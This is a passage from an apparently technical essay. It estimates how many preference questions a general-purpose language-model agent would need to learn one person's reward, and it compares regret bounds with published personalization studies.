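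| Wrong model that imitates the same reward everywhere | Nothing in the person's behaviour | Evidence about what the person regards as a mistake |

A nonempty feasible set may still exclude the true reward. Suppose the couriers' errands were worth 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first courier would miss 2, twice the declared limit, but the learner would still conclude that each errand is worth 1. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while watching for violations and checking performance on separate data. Here, tightening a common limit until the set was about to become empty would give the wrong answer.

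## Setting a query budget for an open-ended language-model agent

Suppose a language-model agent fixes code, looks things up on the web, books trips and drafts emails for one person. It handles about 20 requests a day, and nobody can list them in advance. The person will answer only a limited number of questions about what they want. No theorem so far describes this agent exactly, but several still apply if we replace their grid squares and moves with other states and actions.

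### Replacing the assumptions

**A known list of states.** The agent's state is everything in its context, including the request, the files it has opened and the pages it has read. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contexts of 2,048 to 2 million tokens. Even the smallest of these figures allow more than 10^9226 possible contexts, so every bound that grows with the number of states is useless. The bonus method is useless too, because each of its seven demonstrations contains a decision for every state.

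The list can be replaced by a fixed set of numerical features that describe any piece of work, such as length, cost or the share of tests that pass. The bounds on mistakes and regret still hold, because they depend only on the number of features.

The regret bounds assume known dynamics, but the agent can't know how a website will respond or whether a script will crash. A developer can often avoid this problem by letting the agent finish several drafts in a sandbox, so that the request becomes a single choice among finished results. The bounds then hold, but they compare the agent with its own best draft, not with the best possible work. Drafting doesn't solve the problem for actions like sending an email or deleting a file, because their consequences come only after the act. The agent then has to learn the dynamics, and the exploration bound of Lazzati and colleagues grows with the fifth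 power of the run's length. Going from 20 steps to 200 would multiply their 1.9 billion episodes by 100,000.

The bounds hold only if the person's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen fixed features, whether those are written by hand or, as Villin and colleagues suggest, taken from the last hidden layer of a neural network. If the features leave out a preference, this causes a bias that further answers can't reduce, as in the transfer theorem.

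A single reward function may not fit one person across all tasks. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. Separate weights for each kind of task solve this, but they increase the number of unknowns to 500 for 50 features and ten kinds of task.

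Changes in a person's tastes over time are harder to handle. Dewasurendra's robust theorem treats someone whose tastes have drifted as an expert who makes errors. If their current choices fall short of optimal by 0.01 per task under their old reward, the bound on total loss rises by at least 100 over 10,000 tasks. Worse, the theorem still measures loss against the old reward, which is no longer what the person wants.

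Demonstrations require an expert who can do the task, but people often give an agent a task because they can't do it themselves. They can still compare finished drafts. The bounds for comparisons hold for any difference they notice, but not for one they miss, such as a security flaw in a patch.

### Three budgets for the same agent

The agent's loss on each task ranges from 0, for choosing the best draft, to 1, for the worst possible choice. An agent that always made the worst choice would lose 20 a day, so a limit of 231 on total loss excludes no behavior before the twelfth day. The table applies the earlier bounds to three kinds of reward function for this agent.

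| | 50 hand-chosen features | Six base rewards learned from other people | Neural network with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers for this person | 50 | 6 | 1 billion |
| Fewest yes/no answers that fix each weight to within 0.1 | 167 | 20 | No useful figure, since different weights can give the same reward |
| Limit on total loss, weighted vote | 231 | 30 | More than 3 billion |
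| Limit on total loss, revocable metric | 45 | 16 | Does not apply |
| When the best limit starts to rule anything out | Third day | First day | After more than 400,000 years |

With 50 features, the number of answers needed is large but feasible. If two drafts differ in reward by 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, an answer is right only 62% of the time and carries at most 0.044 bits. The minimum then rises from 167 answers to about 3,800, which would take more than ten hours at ten seconds each. That is too long for a sign-up questionnaire, but an agent could collect the answers over months of ordinary use.

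If the person steps in only after the agent makes a serious mistake, such as leaving out something they care about as much as possible, the centroid method limits the number of corrections to about 580 over the agent's lifetime. All these figures assume that the developer thought of the right 50 features.

The middle column looks best because most of the data it relies on comes from other users. Suppose a developer has 1,000 users and describes each draft by 4,096 numbers, the size of the embeddings in the LoRe experiments. Learning 4,096 separate weights for each user gives a loss limit of about 18,800 per user. If all users share six base rewards, Dewasurendra's low-rank bound, with the standard covering constant, gives a limit of about 341 per user. For a later user, the base rewards have already been learned, so only the 16 or 30 in the table applies.

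The base rewards have to come from enough different people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a given model's error on its training data and its error across the population. Suppose the loss has a variance of 0.1 within one person's choices, and people's average losses have a variance of 0.01. With 100 answers from each of 40 people, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.085. Unlimited answers from the same 40 people lower it only to 0.084, while one answer from each of 4,000 people lowers it to 0.015. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore recruit more people before asking anyone more questions.

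The bound gives no practical information for the neural network, but neural reward models may still work with far fewer than three billion comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that developers often train them on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled comparisons. A developer who relies on such a model has evidence from tests but no guarantee that it will work on new tasks.

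If the network can grow until it fits any labelling of any set of answers, its alignment dimension is infinite. The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues then implies that no finite set of training prompts is enough, even for the weaker goal of picking good answers. Labelling d pairs in every possible way takes 2^d different rewards, so a network with a billion 32-bit weights has a finite dimension, but this argument only limits it to 32 billion.

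### What a few answers achieve in practice

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well a handful of answers works when the base rewards or features are already in place.

Shenfeld and colleagues choose each comparison to reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about a user's weights. On simulated users, 15 such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than six base rewards brought little improvement when each user gave 40 answers, so the middle budget uses six. They also tested 28 volunteers, using each person's first 15 comparisons to set their weights. In 15 further comparisons, each volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version.

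The LoRe method of Bose and colleagues also models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards. They tested it on 643 new users from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and on 20 new annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts.

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ran the largest human study, with 960 participants. In one condition, 120 participants compared answers to a question about food according to their own tastes. The method then picked one of 20 candidate answers, and participants compared it with the model's standard answer.

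Two studies used language models to simulate users. In the cold-start study, the CAPE method asks five questions about how a user likes problems explained. Each task has 20 to 30 possible criteria, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, simulate students who each ask a tutor 24 questions and choose between two of six teaching styles each time. The tutor must learn seven numbers per student, one for each style and one for how closely the student follows a rating of which style suits the question.

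| Study | Users | Answers per user | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Preferred to the ordinary answer 67% of the time | 50% if there were no difference |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 643 chatbot users | About 4 | 71% of choices predicted | 61% with one reward for everyone |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 20 annotators | 50 | 66% of choices predicted | 60% with one reward for everyone |
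| Pădurean and colleagues | 120 participants | 10 | Preferred to the standard answer 86% of the time | 44% for a random candidate |
| Bose and colleagues, CAPE | Simulated | 5 | 77–87% of the benefit of knowing everything | 72–82% with average preferences |
| Puech and colleagues | Simulated | 24 | 44–48% of avoidable loss removed | 0% for random pairs |

So between four and 50 answers clearly help, but the last column shows that some of the success doesn't come from the answers. In the CAPE experiments, a response based on the average user already achieved most of the benefit, and five questions added only four to six percentage points. Choosing those questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question.

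The benefit of each extra answer also shrinks quickly. On simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues' method beat the unpersonalised model 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20.

None of these results required identifying the reward. Pădurean and colleagues describe each food answer by 64 numbers, and ten comparisons can't determine 64 weights. But picking the best of 20 candidates can take as few as five yes/no answers. Their method also treats every answer as noise-free, which makes it faster but loses its guarantee. Their theorem for noisy answers gives a limit of several hundred thousand comparisons in this setting, even at a loose tolerance.

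Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each like or dislike 13 features of a text, which makes 8,192 possible users. Telling all of them apart takes at least 13 yes/no answers, but with ten answers the model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices.

Some methods need even less. *VISTA* (2026) estimates a user's values from a few survey answers and stops asking when another question would add too little information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses material such as a user's past reviews instead of comparisons. It matched one of the strongest methods that learn from labelled comparisons on how closely the chosen text resembled what the user actually wrote.

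These experiments are mostly about the style and content of a text. A developer can reasonably budget 10 to 20 answers to learn those preferences. No one yet knows how many answers it takes to learn when a person would want an agent to spend money, contact a stranger or overwrite a file.

### When a generator can write new environments

A developer could also put the person, or someone who knows what that person wants, into test environments. A language model can keep writing new coding sandboxes and mock websites, so the number of candidate environments has no natural limit.

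In the guarantee for Villin and colleagues' gain rule, the length of the list of sandboxes affects only the warm-up, but the list must still be finite. A single pass through 1,000 sandboxes takes 1,000 demonstrations.

Computing time is the other obstacle. To score a candidate sandbox, the learner has to work out the best behaviour in it under the current reward estimate. Scoring 1,000 sandboxes in each of 100 rounds means solving at least 100,000 planning problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues' expected-loss rule also requires planning for many sampled rewards, and by Villin and colleagues' estimate it would need about five million. Each problem can be solved quickly in a small maze, but nobody can compute the best behaviour exactly in a coding sandbox, so the learner would have to approximate it with a trained agent's behaviour.

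Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner consider only a fresh subset of environments in each round. With 20 new sandboxes per round, the gain rule would require solving 2,000 planning problems instead of 100,000. Amin and Singh's greedy learner did well with only ten random mazes per round.

A learner that considers only a random sample of environments loses its worst-case guarantee, which requires it to pick the environment with the largest gain on the whole list. Twenty random candidates have an 88% chance of including one from the best tenth, but only an 18% chance of including one from the best hundredth. Sampling is least reliable when the useful environments are rare. If one sandbox in a million shows whether the person minds losing old backups, 2,000 draws have a 0.2% chance of including it.

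A compromise is to draw 300 environments once and treat them as the fixed list. The theorem then applies to those 300. If at least 1% of the generator's environments reveal a given preference, the list has at least a 95% chance of including one that does. The chance is lower for rarer preferences, and if the list misses one, more demonstrations from those environments won't help.

The learner can also reduce planning by choosing all the environments in advance, as if every reward were zero. In Villin and colleagues' model, the best policy is then to act at random, so the learner doesn't have to compute it. But random typing in a coding sandbox rarely reaches a decision that matters, so this shortcut would probably miss most of what the learner could find out from a sandbox.

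### The case that identification is out of reach

An agent that accepts any request may never run out of unknowns, unlike a learner on a grid, which has a fixed number of squares. Someone who has used the agent for a year to fix code and book trips might ask it to tidy a shared drive or answer an angry relative. These requests depend on considerations that no earlier choice involved, so further answers about code and trips would not help. Bose and colleagues observe in their CAPE paper that even users with long histories become new users again when a task depends on preferences that their past interactions did not cover.

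On this view, aiming for low regret doesn't avoid the problem, because the limits on regret depend on the number of unknowns. Suppose one request in 50 depends entirely on a preference the agent has no evidence about, and it guesses wrong half the time. At 20 requests a day, it makes such a mistake every five days on average, for as long as it works. Dewasurendra's lower bound of d/2 comes from the same situation, and for this agent d keeps growing.

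The tutoring experiment lends some support, though it covers only one kind of task. Puech and colleagues calculated in hindsight which weights would have served each student best. Their method achieved 54–57% of what those weights achieve. Even the best weights remove only about four-fifths of the avoidable loss. Part of the remaining loss is noise in the simulated choices, and the rest must come from preferences about particular questions that seven fixed weights can't express.

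### The case that low regret is enough

The person wants their requests handled well, which doesn't require the agent to know what they would want in situations that never arise. Regret bounds fit this goal because they don't require identifying the reward function. With 50 adequate features, the agent's total loss is at most the loss from 45 worst-possible choices, even over decades of work.

The agent can also ask before it acts, an option excluded in the lower-bound proofs. Without knowing the person's opinion, it can check whether the drafts for a new request differ in some feature that earlier choices never tested. If this happens once in 50 requests, the agent asks two extra questions every five days, which few people would find a burden.

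Known preferences may also partly predict new ones. People who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions, and CAPE uses such correlations to predict how people would answer questions they haven't been asked. Only a few base rewards were useful in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that people's tastes vary in only a few ways, at least in how they like a chatbot to write.

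Asking first works only if the agent's features can represent what is new. An agent with no feature for "other people use these files" sees nothing unusual in a request to tidy the drive, so it won't ask, and the bound doesn't apply to the resulting loss.

### A measurement that would separate them

Both sides can accept every theorem, but they disagree about whether the number of preferences that matter levels off as a person's tasks accumulate, and about how much the agent loses each time it meets a new preference. The existing studies can't settle this because Pădurean and colleagues treat each question separately, the simulated students leave after 24 questions, and the CAPE experiments don't cover learning across sessions.

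A better study would follow a few hundred people who use the same agent for all kinds of work over six months. Each month, the researchers would fit a person's weights to the choices so far and freeze them. They would then ask the person to judge a random sample of the next month's work carefully, along with every irreversible action the agent proposed. From this they could calculate three things:

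- the loss under the frozen weights,
- the number of directions in which the new options differ but earlier options did not, and
- the loss that would remain if one set of weights, chosen in hindsight, had to fit all the months together.

The hindsight figure is needed because of the shared drive. When the agent lacks a feature the person cares about, the count of new directions doesn't reflect that preference, but no single set of weights will fit the person's choices. Repeating some questions would show how much of the misfit comes from inconsistent answers.

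If the total number of directions went from 40 after the first month to 46, 48 and 48 in the next three, and the hindsight loss stayed flat, low regret would be a realistic goal. A few hundred answers might then cover most of a person's requests. If the total went from 40 to 80 to 120, or if the hindsight loss rose with each new kind of task, identifying the reward function would be infeasible. Regret could not be kept under a fixed limit either, unless the agent recognised new preferences in time to ask about them. The researchers would have to report irreversible actions separately, because a total loss of 45 could come from 4,500 slightly clumsy emails or from 45 deleted drives.
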